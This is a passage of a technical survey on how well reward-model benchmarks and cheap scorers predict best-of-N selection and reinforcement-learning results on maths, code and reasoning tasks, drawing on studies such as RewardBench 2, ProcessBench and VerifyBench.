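Scores on RewardBench 2, where a reward model must pick the one correct response out of four, correlate much more closely with answer accuracy. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models in best-of-16, with candidates from Tulu 3 8B SFT, an early training stage of an open 8-billion-parameter model. The seven tasks included GSM8K, MATH, programming, factual questions and instruction following. The reward models' average scores on RewardBench 2 had a correlation of 0.87 with their average scores over these tasks.

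Of the benchmark's six domains, factuality correlated most strongly with the overall results. The mathematics domain predicted results on GSM8K, MATH and the programming test especially well, so a developer who cares about mathematics should look at that domain as well as the average.

The correlation may be lower in other conditions. Malik and colleagues also tried three stronger generators, but so many of each generator's 16 candidates were correct that the choice among them revealed little about a reward model. They therefore used the weaker generator, which makes sense for testing reward models but doesn't show how well the benchmark predicts results with a generator that someone would use today.

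Correlation also tends to be higher when the models vary widely in quality. The paper gives individual results for 17 of the reward models, including three poor ones from a group the researchers deliberately trained on reversed preferences. Across all 17, the correlation between RewardBench 2 and best-of-16 is 0.91. Without those three, it falls to 0.66. The lower figure is more relevant to developers, who usually choose among reasonably good reward models.

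A high correlation also doesn't guarantee that the top model on a benchmark is a good choice. Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested the reward model that scored highest on the original RewardBench, which also covers chat, programming and safety. They had the model choose among 100 candidates from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct.

| Way of choosing | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | MMLU College | MMLU Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
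| First candidate | 78.0 | 42.9 | 82.6 | 69.9 |
| Majority voting | 83.0 | 47.4 | 84.1 | 74.4 |
| Top reward model on RewardBench | 78.2 | 49.7 | 86.0 | 77.0 |
| Average of the top ten on RewardBench | 75.4 | 41.3 | 88.1 | 71.4 |
| Ceiling (pass@100) | 98.6 | 81.0 | 96.0 | 92.0 |

On MATH-500, the leading reward model did hardly better than taking the first candidate. On the other three sets, it beat voting by about two points. Weaver, a weighted combination of 33 scorers, reached 93.4% on MATH-500 in the same study, so the leading reward model had failed to select many correct answers that were available.

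### Testing on the same kind of problem

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment that helps explain why a general ranking can fail in mathematics. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, they trained ten reward models from Llama-3-instruct-8B, each with the preferred and rejected responses swapped in a different share of its training data. They then treated each model in turn as the truth and measured how well the other nine agreed with it. This gave them 90 pairs in which they knew the "true" score of every response.

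Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with best-of-N results. A rank correlation compares two orderings instead of the scores. On mathematics prompts, best-of-N results had a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on chat, programming or safety.

Real reward models may behave differently. The "true" score came from another reward model, not from checked answers, and the ten models differed only in how many random label errors their training data contained. A real reward model's errors are more systematic; for example, it might score long solutions too highly or miss a particular kind of algebra mistake.

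Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRM*, found a strong link in a different task, where a language model has to call software tools with the right settings. Their benchmark has 1,500 requests, each with a correct and an incorrect call. They compared the scores of 11 reward models with best-of-32 results for six generators of 1 to 70 billion parameters. The correlation averaged 0.84 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.94 across generators. The link was also strong for large generators, a case Malik and colleagues could not test with their tasks. But only three of the 11 reward models had been trained specifically on tool calls, so part of the correlation may reflect the gap between those three and the rest.

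### Ranking solutions to the same problem

RewardBench 2 and the tool-calling benchmark both have a reward model compare responses to the same request. ProcessBench has it judge each solution separately, usually against a fixed threshold. This may be one reason ProcessBench scores are less closely linked to best-of-N results, since best-of-N only requires a correct solution to score higher than the wrong solutions to the same problem.

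In the invented example below, a generator produces ten solutions to an easy problem, nine of them right, and ten to a hard problem, two of them right. Two reward models each score all 20 solutions, and a solution counts as "correct" if it scores above 0.5.

| | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on the easy problem | 0.9 for every solution | 0.4 if right, 0.3 if wrong |
| Scores on the hard problem | 0.2 for every solution | 0.9 if right, 0.8 if wrong |
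| Correct verdicts | 17 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Chance that best-of-10 is right, easy problem | 90% | 100% |
| Chance that best-of-10 is right, hard problem | 20% | 100% |

Model A has learned only which problem is hard. Its verdicts are 85% accurate, but choosing answers by its scores is no better than choosing at random. Model B's verdicts are nearly all wrong, but choosing by its scores always gives a correct answer. Real reward models are less extreme, but any test that pools solutions to many problems gives some credit for recognising easy problems.

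This is why Li and Zhu's within-problem AUROC is a better guide to best-of-N than accuracy over a mixed collection. It measures the chance that a correct solution scores higher than a wrong one to the same problem. Absolute scores do matter in other systems. For example, Model B would be useless in a system that keeps generating solutions until one scores above a set threshold.

Wen and colleagues found that a test predicts best-of-N performance better when it has more responses per prompt. The rank correlation was about 0.66 with five responses and 0.64 with two. For a fixed total number of responses, adding responses per prompt was generally more useful than adding prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test grew. *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) likewise suggests that the weak link between benchmark scores and later results could be partly due to neglect of segment-level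 tests, which examine scores for individual outputs instead of overall averages.

### Why the link is weaker for training

Benchmark scores are a less reliable guide when the reward model is used to train a generator. Malik and colleagues used the same 17 reward models to train the same generator, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO, a common reinforcement learning method. The generator averaged 54.1 on nine tasks before training.

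Nine reward models from the Tulu family scored from about 50 to 69 on RewardBench 2, but training with them raised the generator's average to nearly the same level each time, between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the highest benchmark score, 72.9, was built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. It was also the best of the 17 in best-of-16, but training with it only raised the generator's average to 54.5. Without the three poor reward models, the correlation between benchmark scores and training results is −0.72.

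Malik and colleagues attribute the failures to differences between the reward model and the generator. Results were worst when the two came from different base models, and they also fell when the two were trained on different prompts. Best-of-N chooses among a fixed set of solutions, whereas reinforcement learning keeps changing the generator, so the reward model has to score responses that may be unlike any in its training data.

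The size of the differences between scores also matters in training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied the variance of a reward model's scores over a generator's responses to one prompt. Suppose one reward model scores three responses 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another scores them 0.51, 0.50 and 0.49. Both rank the responses the same way, so best-of-3 picks the same one. But reinforcement learning updates the generator using the differences between scores, which are 40 times smaller with the second model.

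Razin and colleagues proved that the time needed to raise the average reward by a given amount is at least proportional to V^(−1/3), where V is the variance averaged over the training prompts. In the example, the second model's variance is 1,600 times smaller, so this minimum time is about 12 times longer. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the responses the generator usually writes and widely spread scores to unlikely ones, rescaling all its scores doesn't remove the problem.

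In one experiment, researchers trained Pythia-2.8B, a small language model, on general requests and used another reward model as the "true" score. One reward model ranked every pair of responses correctly, but its scores had been deliberately compressed. Pythia improved more slowly with it than with less accurate reward models, even though the best of those ranked only 66% of pairs of Pythia's own responses correctly. After one pass through the training data, the gain in true score correlated at 0.83 with the variance of the reward model's scores and at −0.28 with its accuracy on Pythia's responses. The second correlation is negative partly because the analysis included the artificial model with compressed scores. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

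Razin and colleagues also proved that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best possible choice for best-of-N. A reward model that uses little compute could therefore match one that uses more in best-of-N, but be worse or better for training another model.

### What a claim of "no loss" should report

A benchmark score alone isn't enough to show that a reward model using less compute is as good as one using more. A fair claim needs the answer accuracy of both models on the same candidates, along with the accuracy of majority voting and pass@N. Readers need the voting result to tell whether the model using more compute improved on voting at all, and pass@N to tell whether a better scorer could have picked more correct answers from those candidates.

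The two released Qwen process reward models are a good test case because the smaller one uses about a tenth of the computation per solution and scores only about five points lower on ProcessBench. The table shows the average best-of-8 accuracy on the same seven sets with two generators.

| Generator | Majority voting | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Ceiling (pass@8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
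| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 66.2 | 67.6 | 69.3 | 74.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct | 70.2 | 69.9 | 70.7 | 77.5 |

With the smaller generator, the 7-billion-parameter reward model kept 98% of the larger reward model's accuracy but only 45% of its gain over voting. With the larger generator, it kept 99% of the accuracy but none of the gain, because it did worse than voting. The benchmark scores are the same in both rows, so no one could have predicted this difference from them. Even the larger reward model closed only about a third of the gap between voting and the ceiling in the first row, and less than a tenth in the second.

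Showing that accuracy has not dropped also takes enough problems. Suppose two reward models tie on MATH-500, but on 10% of the problems one picks a right answer and the other a wrong one. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in accuracy then runs from −2.8 to 2.8 points. The larger Qwen reward model gained 3.1 points over voting in the first row, so a model could lose most of a gain that size and still tie on 500 problems. Narrowing the interval to one point either way would take about 3,800 problems.

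## Whether cheap scoring holds on hard problems, new tasks and many candidates

When a scorer that uses less compute matches one that uses more, the match has been shown only for the kind of problem, the generator and the number of candidates tested. Researchers tested both HSRM and the distilled version of Weaver on problems from the same sets that they used for training. Small differences between scorers can matter much more when users ask harder questions or questions about other subjects, or when developers sample hundreds of solutions.

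### The limit set by false acceptances

Consider a scorer that only accepts or rejects each solution, after which the system returns one of the accepted solutions at random. Suppose that a share p of the candidates is correct, and that the scorer accepts a share t of the correct ones and a share f of the wrong ones. Accepted correct solutions then make up pt of all candidates, and accepted wrong ones make up (1 − p)f. The probability that an accepted solution is correct is therefore

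P(correct | accepted) = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f).

The number of candidates doesn't appear in this formula. Sampling more candidates makes the scorer more likely to accept at least one, but it doesn't make an accepted solution more likely to be correct.

With a scorer that has t = 0.9, raising f from 0.1 to 0.2 lowers the limit from 79% to 66% on a problem that the generator solves 30% of the time, and from 16% to 8% on a problem that it solves 2% of the time. To reach a limit of 90%, the scorer could accept about 4% of the wrong solutions to the first problem, but only 0.2% of those to the second. Hard problems need a far better scorer because almost all the solutions generated for them are wrong.

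*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) gives the exact result for N candidates, which is the limit multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)ᴺ. Here s = pt + (1 − p)f is the chance that the scorer accepts a random candidate. The table applies this formula to the same scorer, with accuracies in percent.

| Correct candidates | N | f = 0.1 | f = 0.2 | Ceiling (pass@N) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 8 | 76.6 | 64.9 | 94.2 |
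| 30% | 64 | 79.4 | 65.9 | 100.0 |
| 2% | 8 | 9.7 | 7.2 | 14.9 |
| 2% | 64 | 15.5 | 8.4 | 72.6 |

On the hard problem, the two scorers are 2.5 points apart with 8 candidates and 7 points apart with 64. A typical test could easily miss the 2.5-point difference.

Real problem sets mix easy and hard problems, so an average success rate can overstate how many problems repeated sampling will solve. Iyengar examined 10,000 solutions by Llama-3-8B-Instruct to each of 128 MATH problems, and 27% were correct on average. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would solve 96% of them at least once. Ten tries actually solved 61%, because the model almost never solved 44 of the problems. With enough samples, the share of problems with at least one correct solution (pass@N) reached 98%, while the accuracy of majority voting stayed near 43%.

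Real scorers can also have a much higher f than the ones in the table. Iyengar found that eight language-model judges of MATH-500 solutions by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct accepted, on average, 93% of the correct solutions and 51% of the wrong ones. At those rates, the limit is 44% for a problem with p = 0.3 and under 4% for one with p = 0.02.

The limit applies to a system that returns a single accepted solution. A vote among the accepted solutions can do better. If 66% of them are correct, the right answer nearly always wins a vote among many solutions, but if only 8% are correct, it wins only when no wrong answer has a larger share.

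### Where graded scores differ

Most reward models give graded scores. With these scores, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches the share of correct solutions among the highest-scoring ones as N grows. This share can be higher or lower than the accuracy limit for a scorer that only accepts or rejects.

Suppose that 30% of candidates are correct and 5% of the correct ones score above 0.99. If 0.1% of the wrong ones also score above 0.99, 96% of the candidates in this top group are correct, but if 2% do, only 52% are. These two cases are hard to tell apart in a test with few candidates. In the second case, only 21% of sets of eight candidates include one from the top group, compared with 85% of sets of 64. Accuracy can therefore fall as N grows, which never happens on a single problem in the accept-or-reject model.

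### Programs that pass weak tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured false acceptances in programming, where unit tests can score answers with very little compute. A system generates programs until one passes the tests. Stroebl and colleagues used the ordinary tests from two sets of programming problems, HumanEval and MBPP, as the scorer, then checked the accepted programs with the much larger test collections of HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

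Accepted programs were wrong more often when they came from weaker generators. For several of these generators, accepted programs were correct less often than a single program by GPT-4o, so no amount of resampling could match GPT-4o's single-attempt accuracy. Most of the effect came from problems with poor tests.

False acceptances also became more common with more attempts. The generator solves easy problems within a few tries, so later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where a program that passes is more likely to be wrong. Stroebl and colleagues gave each correct program a value of 1 and subtracted c for each wrong program that passed. With c = 4, the best limit was at most five attempts for all four Llama-3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted, even though they had up to 200 attempts per problem and applied no penalty for computation.

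The formula above helps explain this. Returning a program is worthwhile only if its chance of being correct exceeds c / (1 + c), which is 80% for c = 4. A scorer with t = 0.9 and f = 0.1 falls just short of that on a problem with p = 0.3, so returning nothing would be better.

These experiments cover only code, and the tests in them accepted every correct program. Reward models also reject some correct solutions.

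Iyengar's results on HumanEval+ measure something different from the previous result, though the two seem to conflict. Across 17 generators, the share of wrong programs that passed the ordinary tests rose with the generator's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. That share can rise even as the share of accepted programs that are wrong falls. Suppose a strong generator is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, while a weak one is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass. About 3% of the strong generator's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak one's.

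The value of f therefore depends on the generator as well as the scorer. Most tests of cheap scoring use small open generators, and a scorer that detects their mistakes may miss those of a stronger one.

### When more candidates lower accuracy

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gave an early mathematical description of what happens when a system relies too heavily on an imperfect reward model. A "gold" reward model took the place of human judges, and smaller ones learned to imitate it. As best-of-N used more candidates, the gold score of the chosen response followed the curve

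R = d(α − βd), where d² = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

Here d measures how far the chosen responses differ from the generator's ordinary ones, and α and β depend on the reward model. R rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. But d grows slowly, from 0.80 with four candidates to 1.78 with 64 and 2.29 with 512. If a reward model did best with 64 candidates, the formula implies that it would not lose its whole gain until there were nearly 900,000. A collapse by N = 64 therefore suggests that the reward model was poorly suited to the task from the start.

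Guo and colleagues saw several such collapses when they compared SWIFT with larger reward models. AQuA in the table is their set of multiple-choice algebra questions.

| Reward model | Problems and generator | One sample | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | 53.0 | 54.8 | 49.8 | 43.4 |
| Math-Shepherd-7B | GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 80.4 | 80.6 | 75.4 | 73.0 |
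| Math-Shepherd-7B | GSM8K, Ministral-8B | 79.6 | 84.8 | 86.8 | 86.8 |
| Eurus-7B | AQuA, Ministral-8B | 56.6 | 48.4 | 34.6 | 27.2 |
| UltraRM-13B | AQuA, Ministral-8B | 56.6 | 58.4 | 51.4 | 48.0 |
| SWIFT | GSM8K, Llama-3.2-3B | 53.0 | 80.0 | 86.4 | 87.6 |
| SWIFT | AQuA, Ministral-8B | 56.6 | 75.2 | 75.8 | 78.0 |

The reward models that failed are far larger than SWIFT, but SWIFT was trained on the same generator's solutions to the same kind of problem. When Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Eurus-7B on those solutions, its accuracy on AQuA with 64 candidates from Ministral-8B rose from 27.2% to 71.0%. Most of that failure therefore came from poorly matched training data.

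*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) tests four reward models with far more candidates, 8,192 per problem from Phi-3-Mini. It also introduces a more cautious rule than always returning the top-scoring response. The rule picks a response at random, with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds a cutoff. With a cutoff of 0.5, a response that scores 0.9 is only twice as likely to be picked as an equally common one that scores 0.7, so a rare, overrated response is seldom picked. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy from a single sample.

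| Reward model | Parameters (billions) | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, cautious rule | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, cautious rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 | −5.6 | 0.9 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM | 2 | 4.1 | 5.6 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM | 3 | 12.1 | 12.0 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| ArmoRM | 7 | 13.1 | 12.4 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The smallest reward model did worst, and on GSM8K using it gave lower accuracy than taking a single sample. But the 3-billion-parameter model did much better on MATH than the 7-billion-parameter one. The cautious rule mainly helped where best-of-N did poorly, although many of the differences were within the margin of error.

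Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-N can get worse once N is too large. In their analysis, the N with the best guarantee is roughly proportional to ε^(−2/3), where ε is the reward model's typical error on the generator's responses. Doubling the error lowers that N by about 37%, so a developer who switches to a less accurate scorer may also need to use fewer candidates. The guarantee covers the worst case, so the best N in practice may be higher.

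### Penalizing unusual solutions

A reward model is less reliable on responses unlike those it trained on, and a large set of candidates contains more of them. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, add a penalty for unusual responses. They train a small network to predict the reward model's hidden states on the generator's typical responses. Its predictions are worse for unusual responses, so the system subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward:

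adjusted score = reward − λ × prediction error.

If two responses have rewards of 2.0 and 1.5 and errors of 1.2 and 0.2, setting λ to 0.8 gives them adjusted scores of 1.04 and 1.34, so the second ranks higher.

Yu and colleagues used OASST to choose among up to 512 candidates from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. They trained the extra network only on responses to GSM8K problems but also tested it on MATH-500 and BigBench-Hard, a collection of varied reasoning tasks.

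| Problem set | OASST, best N | OASST, N = 512 | OASST with penalty, N = 512 | Penalty alone, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty reduced the losses on all three sets and takes about as much computation as OASST. But on the two unfamiliar sets, the system did best when it ignored OASST and returned the most typical response. Majority voting also favors typical answers and needs no extra network, but the main comparison doesn't include it.

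The MATH-500 results are strangely low, given that Guo and colleagues measured 39.0% for a single sample from the same generator on MATH problems. Differences in prompts or answer checking may have affected the scores.

### New generators and subjects

Math-Shepherd's performance can depend heavily on which model writes the solutions. On GSM8K, it beat majority voting with solutions from DeepSeek-67B, but with 16 or 64 candidates from Llama-3.2-3B it did worse than a single sample. Writing style may be one reason, since Liu and colleagues note that Llama models tend to write fewer, more structured steps, while Qwen models write longer solutions.

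Their survey also cites an experiment in which Levine and colleagues replaced some words in the responses with random ones, and a reward model's accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.7%. Translating the prompts into other languages lowered it only to 70.3%. Replacing words at random is a cruder change than switching generators, but the drop shows that a reward model can be sensitive to wording.

Liu and colleagues conclude that discriminative reward models generalize worse than generative ones. They draw partly on *Generative Verifiers* and *Process Reward Models That Think*, two studies that built both kinds from the same base model. The table shows the two studies' best-of-N results in percent. Many of these figures are approximate because Liu and colleagues read them from charts.

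| Problems | Generator | N | Discriminative | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar: algorithmic tasks | Gemma-2B | 32 | 37.0 | 45.3 |
| Familiar: GSM8K | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 16 | 91.0 | 93.4 |
| Familiar: MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-14B | 32 | 80.0 | 87.0 |
| Familiar: AIME 2024 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 8 | 30.0 | 33.0 |
| New: MATH-500 | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 32 | 39.0 | 44.6 |
| New: MMLU | Gemini 1.0 Pro | 32 | 53.0 | 56.1 |
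| New: GPQA physics | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 32 | 64.0 | 73.0 |
| New: LiveCodeBench (programming) | Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 32 | 62.0 | 66.0 |

The generative models scored higher in every comparison, but their average lead was about the same on familiar problems (5.2 points) as on new ones (5.4 points). These results support using written assessments in general more than they support the claim that discriminative models break down on new tasks. The table doesn't include majority voting or how much computation each method used.

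Process reward models seem to score new subjects better when those subjects are closer to the training data. Liu and colleagues cite work by Zeng and colleagues in which a process reward model trained on mathematics carried over to physics and chemistry but did much worse in psychology and history.

Process reward models can also work on problems harder than the ones they were trained on. Sun and colleagues, also cited in the survey, trained them on easier problems and used them for weighted voting on harder ones, where accuracy was 8% to 10% higher than with majority voting.

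### Consistent solutions and correct ones

A scorer may do well on familiar problems without checking whether a solution answers the question. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* by hiding the question from the scorer. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote 16 solutions per problem, and a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model from Skywork chose one.

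| Text given to the reward model | MATH-500 | GSM8K | OlympiadBench | Minerva Math | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and full solution | 85.4 | 96.9 | 45.0 | 38.6 | 66.5 |
| Solution without the question | 86.0 | 96.1 | 45.3 | 37.1 | 66.1 |
| Question and second half of the solution | 85.4 | 96.0 | 43.1 | 37.5 | 65.5 |

Without a reward model, the generator averaged 64.4%. Adding the reward model raised this by 2.1 points when it was given the question and 1.7 points when it wasn't, so about four-fifths of the gain remained without the question.

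Changing the numbers in the question altered the scores much more than deleting the question did, so the reward model did use the question when it was there. Xu, Dong and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly check whether a text is consistent. This often works because a solution usually repeats the important facts from the question, and a mistake in the algebra makes it inconsistent. It works less well if the generator misreads the question and then solves the wrong problem without error. Such misreadings may be more common on unfamiliar tasks.

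Answer accuracy also misses faulty reasoning that reaches the correct answer. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared automatic checks of final answers with manual checks of whole solutions. The gap between them remained as the number of candidates grew, and it was larger on harder problem sets. A scorer that uses less compute could therefore match the answer accuracy of one that uses more, but choose solutions with worse reasoning.

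### Models that think at length

Many process reward models were trained on short, tidy solutions, not on the long reasoning that models such as DeepSeek-R1 write before answering. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (2025) examines how four of these reward models (Math-Shepherd, Skywork-PRM-7B and the two Qwen process reward models) score long reasoning from Gemini and DeepSeek-R1. The paper also introduces a reward model for this kind of reasoning that scores both the individual steps and the overall strategy.

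*Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) argues that process reward models, including ReasonFlux-PRM, still capture too little of how distant parts of a long text relate. For example, a generator may drop an idea and return to it much later. The paper's own reward model learns from comparisons between whole texts instead of labels on single steps.

Liu and colleagues report that choosing among DeepSeek-R1's outputs with scores based on the model's own internal signals gave answers at least 3.3% more accurate than choosing with external process reward models. The results in *Hidden States as Early Signals*, where a tiny network beat a 7-billion-parameter process reward model, also come from models that generate long chains of reasoning. They are the best evidence that a scorer that needs little compute can work on hard problems with many candidates.

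But they don't show that the tiny network would beat a large reward model trained on the same long texts. Size alone doesn't solve the problem, since a 72-billion-parameter outcome reward model did worse than majority voting in the GenSelect tests.

### Replies from supporters of cheap scoring

In response to the evidence on new tasks, supporters can argue that the scorer can be retrained. Training a scorer as small as SWIFT takes little computation, and the labels can come from existing material. For example, *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) trained a process reward model on official explanations of law school admission test questions. When graded against those explanations, reasoning that led to a correct answer scored 0.89 on average, compared with 0.47 for reasoning that led to a wrong one.

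Retraining is harder when the generator rarely succeeds. If it solves a problem in 2% of attempts, eight samples contain no correct solution 85% of the time, and even 64 samples contain none 27% of the time. A scorer trained by comparing correct and wrong solutions can't use a problem whose samples are all wrong. Hard problem sets are also often small, which is one possible reason for HSRM's weaker results on AIME.

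Supporters of cheap scoring can also point out that expensive scorers fail on many of the same problems. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong MATH-500 answers and found that a third were accepted by at least six of the eight judges. Asking more judges didn't help. Replacing a single call with a majority vote over nine raised the share of correct solutions accepted from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it also raised the share of wrong solutions accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. Answer accuracy changed by at most 0.3 points.

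On GPQA, however, using nine calls raised accuracy by 1.2 points with four candidates, 3.3 with 16 and 4.8 with 64. The benefit grew with the number of candidates, as expected from the false-acceptance formula. Some expensive scorers are also far better than others on hard problems. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 scored almost twice as high as Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B at finding the first wrong step.

Combining many scorers, as Weaver does, helps on some benchmarks but not on others. In Iyengar's tests, choosing the solution with the highest Weaver score gave 86% to 93% accuracy on MATH-500 with 4 to 64 candidates, well above the 81% from the judges. On GPQA it gave about 43%, while a single judge call gave 46% to 49%. Saad-Falcon and colleagues reported 72.1% for Weaver on GPQA Diamond, but they used a smaller set of questions, a newer generator and 100 candidates, which may explain part of the difference.

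### Using calibration to find doubtful cases

A system could use a low-compute scorer for most problems and send only doubtful ones to a scorer that uses more compute. For this to work well, the first scorer should be calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the solutions it scores at 0.8 are correct.

Calibration can change with the generator. Iyengar compared 19 reward models on MATH-500 solutions by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the larger generator's wrong solutions more often. When Iyengar set a separate threshold for each generator, so that 90% of its correct solutions passed, only nine of the 19 did so, about what one would expect by chance. Adjusting the threshold can thus correct for a shift in all the scores, but it can't improve the ranking of solutions.

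Difficulty can also affect calibration. The threshold that worked best on GSM8K made Skywork-PRM-7B too strict on the OlympiadBench part of ProcessBench. A process reward model that is well calibrated on school problems may therefore send too many correct olympiad solutions for a second check.

A developer can measure such changes on a small labeled sample from the new task. Iyengar's planning method, SPLIT, does this with about 32 solutions to each sample problem, then chooses the generator, the number of candidates and the amount of checking. On new problems from the same benchmarks, its choices came within 0.02 to 0.8 points of the best ones in hindsight.

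One test used SWE-Bench Verified, where software agents fix bugs in real programs. When the agent made only one attempt, rejecting patches that scored below 0.5 lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the system discarded correct patches and had no alternative to return. SPLIT used no scorer for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

Predictions based on the judges' average acceptance rates across the whole sample were not always accurate. On GPQA with 64 candidates, this method predicted that nine calls would add 10.0 points, but they added 4.8. The judges' accuracy varied with the difficulty of the question, and using each sample problem's own rates gave a prediction of 4.6 points. The sample therefore has to include hard problems with known answers.

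### The gap to the ceiling

Supporters' last reply is that scorers that use little compute are often closer in accuracy to those that use much more than either is to pass@N. Zhang and colleagues tested scorers on seven mathematics sets, with eight candidates per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct. Replacing the 7-billion-parameter Qwen process reward model with the 72-billion-parameter one closed less than a ninth of the smaller model's gap to pass@8.

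This is a good reason not to make that particular upgrade, but a better scorer could still help, since both models may be poor at choosing among these solutions. The ceiling can also be misleading, because random guessing on a four-option multiple-choice test gives a pass@16 of 99%.

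## Whether cheap rewards are good enough for training

When a reward model chooses among finished solutions, an error can make at most one answer wrong. In reinforcement learning, each reward also changes the generator that writes the next solutions, so the same error can grow. Training also needs far more scores. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on batches of 1,024 problems, with eight solutions per problem. At one batch per step, a run of 700 steps takes about 5.7 million rewards, which is a strong reason to use little compute on each one.

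Most of the experiments below use an algorithm called GRPO, which compares solutions to the same problem. If solution i gets reward rᵢ, its advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose two of eight solutions are correct and get a reward of 1, while the rest get 0. The correct ones have an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If the scorer mistakenly rejects one of the correct solutions, that solution's advantage becomes −0.38, and training discourages it. If the scorer rejects both, every advantage is zero and the generator learns nothing from the problem.

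### Checking answers with rules

The common reward that takes the least compute comes from a simple program, not a reward model. The program extracts the final answer from a solution, converts it to a standard form and compares it with a reference answer. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that most open reasoning models now learn from automatic checks of this kind or, for code, from running the model's code on tests.

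Rule-based checkers reject correct answers written in an unexpected form, such as 45° when the reference is π/4. They also accept correct answers reached through wrong reasoning, because they check only the final answer. ProcessBench showed that such solutions are common on hard problems, and rewarding them can reinforce the faulty reasoning.

Huang and colleagues measured how often three widely used programs recognise a correct final answer. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B generated the solutions, and GPT-4o labelled which answers were correct. Its labels agreed closely with those of human checkers. The table shows the percentage of correct answers each program accepted on problems from five training sets.

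| Program | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | WebInstruct-Verified (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92 | 86 | 89 | 78 | 35 |
| Qwen-Math | 95 | 94 | 94 | 86 | 58 |
| Hugging Face Math-Verify | 95 | 94 | 95 | 88 | 47 |

When a program accepted an answer, the answer was right at least 98% of the time. The programs rejected more correct answers from stronger generators than from weaker ones, so these mistaken rejections may increase as generators improve.

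*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure. Two language models reviewed about 226,000 answers by DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B that a rule-based checker had rejected, and agreed that 38.5% were correct. The paper's abstract presents this as a share of all responses, but it is a share of the rejected ones, which can be a much higher percentage. For example, if 850 of 1,000 answers are correct and a checker rejects 7% of those, it rejects about 60 correct answers along with the 150 wrong ones. The wrongly rejected answers are then 28% of the rejections but about 6% of all answers.

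These errors do the most harm early in training, when correct solutions are rare. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, the rules marked no solution correct for 50% of the problems, compared with 35% when language models checked the solutions. The generator had therefore solved 15% of the problems at least once but got no reward.

### VerifyBench

A language model can identify 45° and π/4 as the same angle. Some developers therefore use a model-based checker, a reward model that compares the generator's response with the reference answer. This is easier than finding a mistake without a reference, so a small model may be good enough.

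Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built *VerifyBench* to test such checkers. It has 1,000 questions in mathematics, logic and general reasoning, each with one correct and one wrong response. The answers are divided equally among numbers, formulas, multiple-choice options and short text, and at least two people labelled every response. For a harder version, VerifyBench-Hard, 18 open models wrote about 1.45 million responses, and human annotators labelled a sample of those on which five strong language models split three to two. The final set has 291 correct responses and 709 wrong ones.

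| Checker | VerifyBench | VerifyBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Rejecting every response | 50.0 | 70.9 |
| Math-Verify (rules) | 67.0 | 76.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 81.1 | 51.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 92.0 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 72.6 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.9 | 87.9 |
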